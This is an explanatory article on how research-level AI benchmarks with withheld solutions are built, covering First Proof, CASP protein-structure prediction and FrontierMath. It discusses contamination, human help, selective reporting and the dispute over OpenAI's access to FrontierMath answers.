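# Research-level benchmarks with withheld solutions: how they are built and what they show about autonomous AI capability

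## What these tests measure and why the answers are kept secret

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks and their answers are often public, which makes a benchmark easy to share but also easy to cheat on, even unintentionally. A few benchmarks avoid this by using questions from current research whose answers specialists have found but not published. The organisers keep these answers, called *withheld solutions*, secret either until the systems have replied or permanently.

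These tests aim to measure what an AI system can do alone, without access to the answer or guidance from an expert. Most examples come from mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a proof is right. The oldest, from biology, is a blind test of protein-structure prediction that has run since 1994.

### Contest problems and research problems

Most mathematics benchmarks use contest questions, as eleven mathematicians complained when they launched their own test in February 2026 (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). AI systems have become very good at answering these. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) treats this as a tipping point.

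The implications for research were less clear. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) compares contests to chess because they have a fixed syllabus, problems that always have solutions, and a large archive of past problems to train on. A research problem is not guaranteed to have a solution. A technique that solved one problem often fails on the next, and one wrong lemma (a small theorem used as a step towards a larger one) invalidates any argument that depends on it. Published papers also help less than one might expect, because they contain finished proofs and leave out the failed attempts.

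*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, scored 95.1% on a set of Olympiad-style problems. But on a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and a little over 82% of those answers were right. Systems have improved a lot since those results from early 2026. By October, the best entrant in the third round of First Proof, the test that the eleven mathematicians started, had solved nine of ten research-level problems (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026).

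A *research-level problem* here is a question that arose in a specialist's own work and takes a specialist between hours and months to answer. Such problems cover only part of research. Abouzaid and his co-authors wrote that their questions test the last and best-specified stage, after someone has found the right question and built the framework for answering it. A system could score perfectly on such a test and still be very bad at choosing what to work on.

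### Four explanations for one correct proof

Suppose a mathematician asks an AI system whether every network of a certain kind splits into two halves with few links between them, and the system returns a correct three-page proof. Checking the proof, however carefully, won't tell her whether the system solved the problem on its own, because the same three pages could have been produced in other ways. An obscure journal may have printed the proof in 1974, and the system's training text may have included it. The system may have found the argument online in somebody's lecture notes. She may have rejected two bad drafts and told the system which half of the second was worth saving. Or she may have asked forty times and kept the one reply that held up.

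The old journal and the lecture notes are both sources of *contamination*, which means that a problem's solution, or something close to it, appears in a system's training data or in sources it can search. Mathematicians repeatedly encountered this with the Erdős problems, a collection of more than a thousand questions from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom lists online as "open" or "solved". In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke reported that OpenAI's model had found published solutions to ten problems that the site did not mark as solved, which they described as literature search. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly through "a kind of souped-up literature search".

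Retrieval of this sort is useful, but it is a different ability from solving, and the two can be very hard to tell apart afterward. Aletheia gave a correct answer to Erdős problem 397, which Bloom's site listed as open. An almost identical problem turned out to have appeared on a 2012 exam for selecting China's Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues checked the system's reasoning logs to make sure it had not taken the solution directly from the literature, but they conceded that the model might still have absorbed it during training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". The system's builders could not settle the question even with its logs, so an outside reader has little chance of doing so.

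Problems whose written solutions have never been public are the safer choice. Some benchmark makers take an easier route and collect questions from papers that appeared after a model's training data ends. The model can't have memorized those answers, but it may find them by searching the web. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that browse the web while answering medical exam questions. In one older question set, the agents could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, and an agent that found a leaked answer was right more than 95% of the time. Leaks affected overall scores by only up to 4%, so they do not account for most of what these agents can do. The effect can be larger on a test with only ten problems, where a single leaked solution can move the score by ten percentage points.

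Withholding the solutions lets organisers leave internet search switched on, as Abouzaid and his co-authors did, because there should be no solutions online to find. Disconnecting the systems from the internet would also keep them from finding answers, but it would make the test less like real mathematical work, since mathematicians routinely look things up.

Keeping a solution secret does not rule out all contamination. Contamination can come from unpublished work. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) describes a dispute over whether outside mathematicians' unpublished research lay behind an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow. Published work may also contain results close to a secret solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes contamination as a range. At one end, a model reproduces a known proof. Towards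 the other, it recombines known results and techniques, as much legitimate research does. Secrecy prevents a model from reproducing a known proof, but experts must judge the other cases.

### Autonomy, harnesses and one-shot runs

In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to work on a question about an optimisation method that had been open for 42 years. The model kept producing wrong proofs that contained interesting steps. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and fed them back with a new prompt. After about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof of a simplified version, and the full result took a few more days. "I had to play the role of the verifier," he told Quanta Magazine. The model sped up the discovery of a real theorem, but we don't know what it would have managed without Ryu.

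Feng and colleagues proposed three grades for such work: primarily human, collaborative, and "essentially autonomous". Work can earn the "essentially autonomous" grade even if people corrected minor inaccuracies in the AI's solution. That is reasonable for describing a published paper, but a test needs a stricter standard, because a fix that looks minor to an expert may be the step the system could not find. In the strict sense, an *autonomous solution* is one whose ideas and content came from the AI system, with no human contribution after someone posed the problem.

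Much of what people call an AI system is ordinary software around a model. This software, called the *harness*, calls one or more models many times, splits up the work and checks the results. In Aletheia, for instance, one component writes a proof, another looks for errors and a third revises, and the cycle repeats until the checker approves the proof or the system reaches a preset limit. The people who write harnesses put mathematical know-how into them. Rethlas, a harness that Liu describes, includes written instructions based on a mathematician's habits, such as trying a simple example first. Such general advice does not spoil the test, because the people who wrote the harness had not seen the problem and could not include hints about it. Secrecy therefore supports the claim that the system worked autonomously, as well as guarding against copying.

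To prevent human help after that point, organisers can require a *one-shot run*, in which the system receives the problem once and returns one final answer. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) defines "in one shot" as "with no further interaction". The term is slightly misleading because a harness may try and discard dozens of proofs inside a single run. This is allowed because the machine does the discarding. In the invented case of the forty replies, a human expert picked out the one correct proof, which takes mathematical skill. Organisers can address this by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and counting the failures.

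### Announced successes and controlled evidence

Public reports of AI mathematics have been weakest at counting failures. When First Proof began, Daniel Spielman of Yale, one of its founders, said that people at the companies that make language models had written almost all of the papers about using them. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he said (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI*). Six months later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. The programmer Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

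Companies can report their failures along with their successes, and sometimes have. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site then marked as open, and published the full results. The system offered 212 candidate answers. Of the 200 that mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed, and another 50 were correct only under a reading of the question that Erdős plainly did not intend. Of the remaining 13, nine were for problems that already had a solution in the literature. The 700 attempts therefore produced four new results, two of which answered only part of a problem. A press release about only those four would have been accurate but would have misled readers about how often the system succeeded. OpenAI also disclosed an approximate number of attempts in October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000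 attempted problems, although Liu notes that about half the manuscripts were unverified at release.

Spielman's "almost all" is probably out of date. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) examined 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 and found 1,712 whose authors disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution from AI. Companies are very unlikely to have written most of those. But wider use does not remove the selection problem. Jin and colleagues labelled 510 open problems in these papers as fully resolved, based on the authors' own descriptions, and mathematicians seldom write papers about failed attempts with AI.

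In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the written version of a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, reduces the usual claim about AI to a template: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can accomplish some research tasks with some success rate. Whether AI "can do research mathematics" depends on how each "some" is filled in. Tao writes that there are now many data points, but most come from outside controlled scientific conditions. People announce successes and not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing power, and how far earlier literature had contaminated the problem.

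None of this makes the announced results false. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, working with the company's model Claude, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced. It shows that a very strong mathematician working with a very strong model can reach a result of that size. We can't tell from the proof how much the model would have done by itself, or how many other famous problems the pair tried. Tao points to First Proof for controlled evidence.

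Adamczewski and Bloom list the issues in Tao's complaint and add another, that different models are seldom tested on the same problems, so announcements do not show which model is better. They argue that a benchmark addresses every issue on the list except contamination. Its makers set the problems in advance, report results on all of them, give every system the same budget, and allow no human help. Contamination depends on which problems they choose and who has the answers.

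### How long the answer stays secret

For First Proof's first round, the organisers published ten questions and posted the answers in encrypted form until a deadline about a week later. Once the answers were released, anyone could examine and dispute both the questions and the solutions, but the set could no longer serve as a secret test. The organisers estimate that a typical mathematician might come up with only a few suitable questions a year, so replacements arrive slowly. Reusing an old set requires precautions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used second-round material in a proof-checking test, which required blocking GitHub and the First Proof website and auditing the pages that the agents visited. Blocking websites also cannot help if a later model has trained on the published solutions.

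Other organisers never release the answers. The research group Epoch AI withholds them for all but a few sample problems in FrontierMath, a set of several hundred. ARC Prize does the same for its private puzzles, on the stated principle that "the test taker must not know what the test will be". Organisers can then give the same problems to successive models and track progress over the years. However, outsiders cannot check whether a question is ambiguous or an official answer is wrong, and they have to trust the organisers' account of who has seen the set. Each use also weakens the secrecy, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to that company's servers.

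The third option is to ask questions that nobody has answered. No answer can leak, but graders have no answer key, and the problem may not be solvable. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* estimates that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution of the kind it asks for, so a system's failure on one of them may not reflect a lack of ability. Open problems can also be solved after they are included in a test. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, moved four items out of its open category after mathematicians or machines settled them in 2026. One was the irrationality of ζ(5), the sum of 1/*n*⁵ over all positive whole numbers *n*.

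## Protein-structure prediction: a blind test run since 1994

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists can quickly and cheaply read a protein's *sequence*, the order of its amino acids. Finding the shape takes much longer, because a laboratory has to crystallise the protein and scatter X-rays off it, freeze it and image it with an electron microscope, or probe it with magnetic fields. The shape largely determines what the protein does, so biologists have wanted for decades to compute the shape from the sequence alone.

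A program that predicts protein structures is easy to overrate if its developers test it on proteins whose shapes they already know. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up a blind test called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Every two years its organisers ask research groups to predict structures that laboratories have not yet made public. The first sixteen rounds used about 1,300 of these structures, or *targets*, according to CASP's call for new ones, and the seventeenth took place in 2026. The organisers have therefore dealt with leaks, human help and repeated attempts for much longer than writers of mathematics benchmarks have.

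### One round, step by step

A round depends on laboratories that are willing to share unfinished work. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 groups from 15 countries did so in 2024. An experimenter who has solved a structure, or expects to soon, can offer it through a web form or by email. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, experimenters can also tick a box when depositing the structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such results. The archive then keeps the entry closed for a fixed period, currently eight weeks. Experimenters may not describe the structure in papers, preprints or conference material until the prediction phase ends.

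The organisers then publish the sequence but not the shape. In the latest round, they released targets from late April to the end of July, according to the timetable (CASP, 2026). Each target has its own deadline, usually 72 hours for automatic servers and two weeks for human experts. A team can submit up to five predicted structures, or *models*, per target. In the 2006 round, teams had to say which of the five they thought best, and this first choice carried the most weight, according to Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*.

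CASP also generally limits the same people to one human group and one server, and they need permission to register more (CASP's *Registration Instructions*). Without this limit, a laboratory could enter twenty versions of one program and advertise whichever happened to score highest.

After the deadline, the organisers collect the experimental structures and score every model. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the part of the test they judge, interpret the scores. They work from anonymised results in a password-protected system, which *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) describes. In 2006 the assessors learned who had made which predictions only after presenting their findings to one another and to the organisers. Every team that wants recognition must publish a short account of its method.

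### The GDT_TS score

CASP's main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test total score". A computer program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one. For each amino acid, it measures how far the prediction has put one particular carbon atom from its true position. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre. Neighbouring amino acids in a chain are a little under 4 Å apart. The program works out what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1 Å of the right place, then within 2, 4 and 8 Å, and averages the four percentages:

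GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage within 1 Å, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids and a model of it gives these counts:

| Distance from the true position | Amino acids | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 Å | 100 | 50 |
| Within 2 Å | 140 | 70 |
| Within 4 Å | 170 | 85 |
| Within 8 Å | 190 | 95 |

The score is (50 + 70 + 85 + 95) / 4 = 75. An amino acid that is 0.8 Å off counts in all four rows, and one that is 6 Å off counts only in the last. The ten that are more than 8 Å off don't count in any row, whether they are 9 Å or 90 Å away.

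That tolerance is deliberate, because the traditional measure, root-mean-square deviation, squares every error before averaging, so one badly placed stretch can dominate the result. If a model places 190 of 200 amino acids exactly right and the last ten 40 Å out of place, the root-mean-square deviation for that alignment is about 9 Å, which looks like a failure, but the GDT_TS score is 95. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* puts the score of largely random models at around 20.

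Assessment still required experts. In 2006 the assessor of the hardest targets found GDT_TS good for drawing up a shortlist, but had to look at the models to rank them. But the experts started from a number that anyone could recompute, which the referees of a mathematical proof do not have.

### What human judgement added

CASP tests two kinds of entrant. A *server* receives a protein's sequence and must return its predicted structures within 72 hours "without any human intervention", so its entry is close to a one-shot run. A *regular* or human group may combine expert knowledge and software however it likes. Both kinds of entrant predict many of the same proteins, so the difference in their scores gives some idea of what the experts contribute.

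In early rounds the experts contributed a lot. By 2006, when servers had 48 hours and human groups usually had three weeks, Moult and his co-authors found that the servers had nearly caught up, even though the human groups could see the servers' models and usually started from them. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* describes the same arrangement in 2020. The gap between the tracks therefore reflects extra time and access to the servers' models as well as expert judgement. This makes a small gap more informative than a large one. If experts barely beat the servers despite these advantages, their judgement is probably not adding much. An easy win is harder to interpret because it could be due to the extra time or the servers' models.

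The 2024 round has an example of each. Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University entered Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 twice, once as a server and once as a human group. For the human entry, he ran the program more times and chose among the results using its confidence scores and his own inspection. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) reports no significant improvement from this. Another laboratory, KiharaLab, did much better with its human entry than with its server. On complexes of several molecules, the human entry averaged 0.626 and the server 0.542 on DockQ, a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the parts fit together. But *Structure Modeling Protocols for Protein Multimer and RNA in CASP16* reports that the human entry also had better input data and used AlphaFold 3, which the server did not. KiharaLab's human entry scored higher than Elofsson's AlphaFold 3 server on only 17 of 33 targets,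 so much of its advantage over KiharaLab's server may have come from the newer program.

Elofsson's comparison is the cleaner one, though he reports that his server entry was not fully automatic. AlphaFold 3 could not handle the largest targets, so he chose where to cut them into pieces. He also chose substitutes for small molecules that the program did not offer. A 72-hour limit makes such manual help harder to give, but the organisers still have to rely largely on entrants to report it.

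For single proteins, the best individual entrant by GDT_TS in 2024 was a server, Yang-Server. Kryshtafovych and his co-authors call this noteworthy, since methods with human input had done better for much of CASP's history. Human skill still contributed to the result. Yang-Server's builders put particular effort into how it collects related sequences from other organisms, which help a program work out a protein's shape, but they did that work before they saw the targets. For RNA, a different type of molecule, *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* found that servers had improved but still did worse than human-guided modelling.

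### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

CASP is best known for the result of its fourteenth round, which DeepMind entered with AlphaFold 2, a deep-learning system trained on the structures in the public archive. Its average GDT_TS across 96 targets was about 88, with a typical error of about 1.5 Å, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. CASP also ranks groups by how many standard deviations they score above the average entrant on each target, summed over all targets. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold 2's total as 244 and the runner-up's as 92. Nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions were comparable in quality to experimental structures.

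Biologists could believe this so quickly in large part because the test was blind. The target structures were not public, so AlphaFold 2 could not have memorised them. DeepMind did not choose the proteins, and it could not quietly drop the ones it predicted badly.

The 2020 scores could not show whether AlphaFold had worked without human help, because DeepMind had entered it as a human group rather than a server, and the rules therefore allowed staff to intervene. Later evidence mostly resolves this question. In 2024, two entries that ran AlphaFold 2, one of them a standard automatic server called ColabFold, each averaged about 85.5 on that round's single-protein targets, by Elofsson's calculation. The targets were different from those in 2020, so the difference between the averages doesn't measure human help. But the 2024 result does show that AlphaFold 2 can reach roughly this accuracy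 on new proteins without an expert steering it.

### The 2024 and 2026 rounds

By 2024 there was little left to measure on single proteins. The best scores rose slightly between 2020 and 2022, then almost stopped rising, even though AlphaFold 3 had come out. Kryshtafovych and his co-authors think most predictions now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, the official assessors, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), found no target whose overall fold the field had got wrong. The remaining difficulties were mostly with large proteins and proteins that change shape when they bind to something else.

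Other categories were far from solved. For complexes of several proteins, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy. Antibodies bound to their antigens were especially hard to predict. For RNA, almost every prediction was poor unless a similar structure was already known, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Predictions of how strongly drug-like molecules bind to proteins were also poor, and giving entrants the experimental structure of the complex did not improve them.

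Summaries of a CASP round can make the field look better than any one program in it, because the organisers often plot the best model that anyone submitted for each target. For drug-like molecules, at least one group had an accurate model for almost every target, but most individual methods had a substantial number of failures. Somebody who needs one structure has no answer key for choosing between the groups' models. Yuan and colleagues also found that most groups were weak at ranking their own models. The same problem arises when a mathematician asks forty times and keeps the reply that holds up, but CASP publishes each group's results as well as the best result for each target.

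For 2026 the organisers focused the test on these failures, with separate categories for immune complexes, drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, proteins with more than one shape, and difficult proteins. Predictions closed on 11 September, and the results conference opened in Rome on 30 November. That day the Xinhua journalists Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, is a harness in the sense used above, because it runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their models. The article gives rankings but no accuracy scores. A team can come first on immune complexes while getting many of them wrong, so the ranking does not show whether the field has improved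 since the plateau of 2024.

### Why secrecy is easier here, and where it fails

CASP has two advantages over a mathematics test. Nobody has to invent the problems, because laboratories work out new structures anyway and only need to delay publishing them. A computer can also score a prediction by comparing its atom positions with those in the solved structure, and a wrong model can still earn partial credit, while a proof with one false step may not.

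Some CASP targets are even more secure than withheld solutions, because the laboratory has not finished solving the structure when the organisers release the sequence, so there is no result to leak. However, the experiment may not succeed in time, and early rounds lost targets that way. In 2006 the organisers took nearly all their targets from large projects that had already solved the structures, and arranged for the biggest contributors' entries to stay closed in the public archive for three weeks. This prevented most losses, but meant that existing solutions had to be protected from leaks.

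Moult and his co-authors report that the organisers released 104 sequences in that round and received structures for 102. The organisers cancelled four targets that became public too early, and the assessors removed three more because the experimental structures were poor, which left 95. Losing four targets in a hundred has little effect on an average. Leaks had been a particular problem in the previous round, and the organisers had shortened the deadlines for human groups partly to reduce them.

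The three poor structures point to another weakness, which is that the reference answers are laboratory measurements and can be wrong. In 2024, an assessor compared predicted models with the experimental structures and suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental ones. Predictions for one protein scored badly because most models showed a flexible loop as a neat spiral, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that the spiral may be a real alternative shape. As predictions approach the accuracy of experiments, a low score becomes weaker evidence that the prediction is wrong.

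Contamination is harder to prevent than leaks. Proteins with a common ancestor keep much the same fold even after their sequences have diverged widely, so an unpublished structure may have a close relative in the public archive, and a program can copy most of the answer from it. CASP's organisers can't remove these relatives, but they can measure how much they help. For decades they have separated targets that have a usable relative, or *template*, from those that don't, and checked whether models are more accurate than the template. In 2006 most of the best models were. For some RNA targets in 2024, the best template still matched the true structure better than any prediction did. Mathematicians have no comparable way to measure how close an existing theorem is to a new one.

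General-purpose AI also depends on known related proteins. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested coding agents on protein-structure prediction. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without them. They were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

CASP's most pressing difficulty now is finding targets that are hard enough. In the call for the 2026 round, the organisers asked laboratories for proteins that AlphaFold 3 struggles to model, because those it models well are probably too easy. They admit that this narrower focus makes good sets of targets harder to collect. In 2024 they had only eight complexes of antibodies and similar molecules, so a single target could move a group's success rate by more than twelve percentage points. Choosing proteins that AlphaFold 3 models poorly would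 also make it look weaker than it is on ordinary proteins, and a lower average score in 2026 would not show that the programs had got worse. The assessors already suspected that slightly easier targets accounted for some of the apparent progress on complexes between 2022 and 2024.

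## FrontierMath: private answers and the question of who may see them

Mathematics has no ready supply of problems like CASP's, so test makers have to get specialists to write questions and keep the answers secret. Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath, as Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced in *FrontierMath* (2024). The best models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems. Contributors later learned that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of the answers, and a review found errors in 42% of the problems. Then, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of the set.

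### How Epoch AI built the set

Epoch worked with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and writers of Olympiad questions. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or an algebraic formula. The chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics was supposed to be no more than 1%. Other mathematicians then reviewed the problems for correctness, ambiguity, difficulty and resistance to guessing.

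The original 300 problems fall into three tiers. The news article *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, compares Tier 1 to difficult undergraduate and Olympiad questions, Tier 2 to advanced graduate work, and Tier 3 to the exploratory problems of an early doctoral student. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent several weeks on a small research project in their own field, then condensed the result into one question with a checkable answer. So only the upper tiers contain research-level problems in the sense used here.

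Epoch published twelve problems as samples and kept the other 338 private. In the standard test, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model receives one problem and can write and run short Python programs while it works. It then submits a small program that returns its answer, which Epoch's software compares with the stored answer. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. The model can use up to one million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but it must answer once it has used 660,000. Nobody helps it during the attempt.

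### A sample problem

One of the public samples concerns a sequence that starts 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues by this rule:

aₙ = 198130309625 aₙ₋₁ + 354973292077 aₙ₋₂ − 427761277677 aₙ₋₃ + 370639957 aₙ₋₄

The task is to find the smallest prime p that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 and for which the function n ↦ aₙ extends to a continuous function on the p-adic integers.

The p-adic integers come from a measure of distance in which two whole numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference. For p = 5, the numbers 1 and 626 are close because they differ by 625, which is 5⁴. The function extends continuously if terms at nearby positions in the sequence are always close.

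The powers of a single number r are a simpler example. When p = 5, the positions 5, 25, 125 and so on get closer to position 0. If r = 2, the terms 2⁵, 2²⁵, 2¹²⁵ and so on all leave remainder 2 after division by 5, while 2⁰ is 1, so they never get close to the term at position 0. If r = 6, they do, because 6⁵ − 1 is divisible by 25, 6²⁵ − 1 by 125, and so on. In general, the powers of r pass the test exactly when r leaves remainder 1 after division by p.

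The sequence in the problem is a mixture of the powers of four numbers, the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial whose coefficients come from the rule. All four roots have to behave like 1. The polynomial must then match (x − 1)⁴ = x⁴ − 4x³ + 6x² − 4x + 1 when only remainders after division by p count. So the four multipliers in the rule must leave the same remainders as 4, −6, 4 and −1, which means that p must divide all of these numbers:

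- 198130309625 − 4
- 354973292077 + 6
- 427761277677 + 4
- 370639957 + 1

The last number is the easiest to factorise: 370639958 = 2 × 13 × 1453 × 9811. Of these primes, only 1453 and 9811 leave remainder 4 when divided by 7. The prime 1453 does not divide the first number on the list, but 9811 divides all four, so the answer is 9811.

About 200 primes below 10,000 leave remainder 4 after division by 7, so a random guess among them has about a 0.5% chance of being right. The most tempting wrong guess is 11, the smallest such prime. It passes a quick numerical check because aₙ and n always leave the same remainder after division by 11, and the failure appears only with higher powers of 11.

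### What a correct number leaves unproved

Epoch's software checks only the number 9811. A solver who noticed the pattern with (x − 1)⁴ in a few small examples but never proved it would get the same point as one with a full proof. Checking only the number makes grading quick and cheap and avoids arguments between referees, but the score doesn't show that the model can prove anything.

Problem authors who read the models' work found that models could reach correct answers without a rigorous argument or the intended method. According to henry, models had solved only three Tier 4 problems at launch, and those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems by Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems. Several models solved them validly, but with numerical shortcuts he had not intended.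 Ken Ono, a number theorist, generally liked a solution to his problem but found its written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Another author thought that models kept getting his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption and didn't try to prove it. He had learned that the truth was more subtle only when he tried to prove it himself.

An unpublished problem can also have a partly published solution. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch allows web searches in some of its tests, so the search was within the rules, but the result is weaker evidence of original problem-solving than the author had intended. Other benchmarks make different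 trade-offs. IMProofBench requires full proofs, and RealMath takes its questions from published research.

### Who had the answers

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. OpenAI then commissioned the original set of 300 problems, which it owns. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch had approached several possible funders, and its agreement with OpenAI barred it from publicly naming the company without permission.

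Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. A contractor's post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, says Epoch told the writers to sign confidentiality agreements and to keep the problems out of email and shared online editors. The contractor had the impression that most of them expected only Epoch to run the benchmark and the questions and answers to stay fully private.

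On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored a little over 25% on FrontierMath, while Epoch had put other models below 2% (Fortune, 2025). An updated version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support that day, but Epoch still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions. The contractor's post raised both matters in January 2025.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied under the post that Epoch had "made a mistake in not being more transparent". He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder and its access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI laboratory was paying but had not named it. Epoch later confirmed that the agreement allowed this, so it could have told every contributor the same from the start.

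By 2026, OpenAI had exclusive access to the following parts of the private set:

| | Private problems | Statements OpenAI could see | Solutions OpenAI could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

Besiroglu also wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. Several readers asked for this in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written agreement would help much, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept to it, and because people often train on data without noticing.

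Other critics thought that a promise not to train on the benchmark did not address the main danger. A company that holds the questions and answers can test every small experimental model on them and keep the designs that score best. It can therefore use the benchmark to guide development without ever training a model on a FrontierMath solution. OpenAI could do this whenever it liked, while its competitors had to wait for Epoch to test their finished models. Some critics added that contributors who had wanted to help warn the world about dangerous AI had instead helped one company build it faster.

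OpenAI's staff denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o3. The contractor had heard second-hand that the company used the problems for validation, which usually means checking a model's progress during development. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, personally believed that the o3 score was legitimate and that OpenAI had no reason to lie about it. But he conceded that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test. Some readers saw little harm in the arrangement, since OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems to train on. Another commenter thought Epoch had been wrong to stay silent, but still guessed that the benefit of informing the public outweighed the harm of speeding up AI.

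Epoch's main remedy was a held-out set. Besiroglu's first reply suggested that it already existed, but Glazer wrote that Epoch was still developing it. According to the clarification, the set would contain 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive their statements but not their solutions. Search Engine Journal's Roger Montti quoted Glazer as promising that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to these problems when Epoch tested o3. The published terms were weaker, because OpenAI would receive the problem statements. For Tier 4, Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems.

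Epoch and the AI companies kept using FrontierMath after this episode, so the economist Paul Romer was premature in calling it "the collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. But the o3 score lost much of its value as evidence, because OpenAI had run the test itself, on problems it owned, with a method nobody outside could repeat. For o3-mini, a smaller related model, OpenAI reported 32% where Epoch measured 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Such differences could explain the gap without contamination, but neither score means much without details of how the test was run.

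Epoch AI set different terms for a later benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it owns alone. It sells access to the benchmark's answer-checking programs to anyone who wants it, though only OpenAI has bought access.

### Scores on seen and unseen problems

If a model had learned the solutions that OpenAI held, it should do better on those problems than on the ones whose solutions Epoch kept back. Epoch published this comparison for two OpenAI models in early 2026:

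| Model and tiers | Solutions held by OpenAI | Solutions held only by Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both did worse on the problems that OpenAI could see, which is the opposite of what memorised answers would produce. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's result gave "no evidence of over-fitting". On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten percentage points higher on the problems OpenAI could see. Epoch found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

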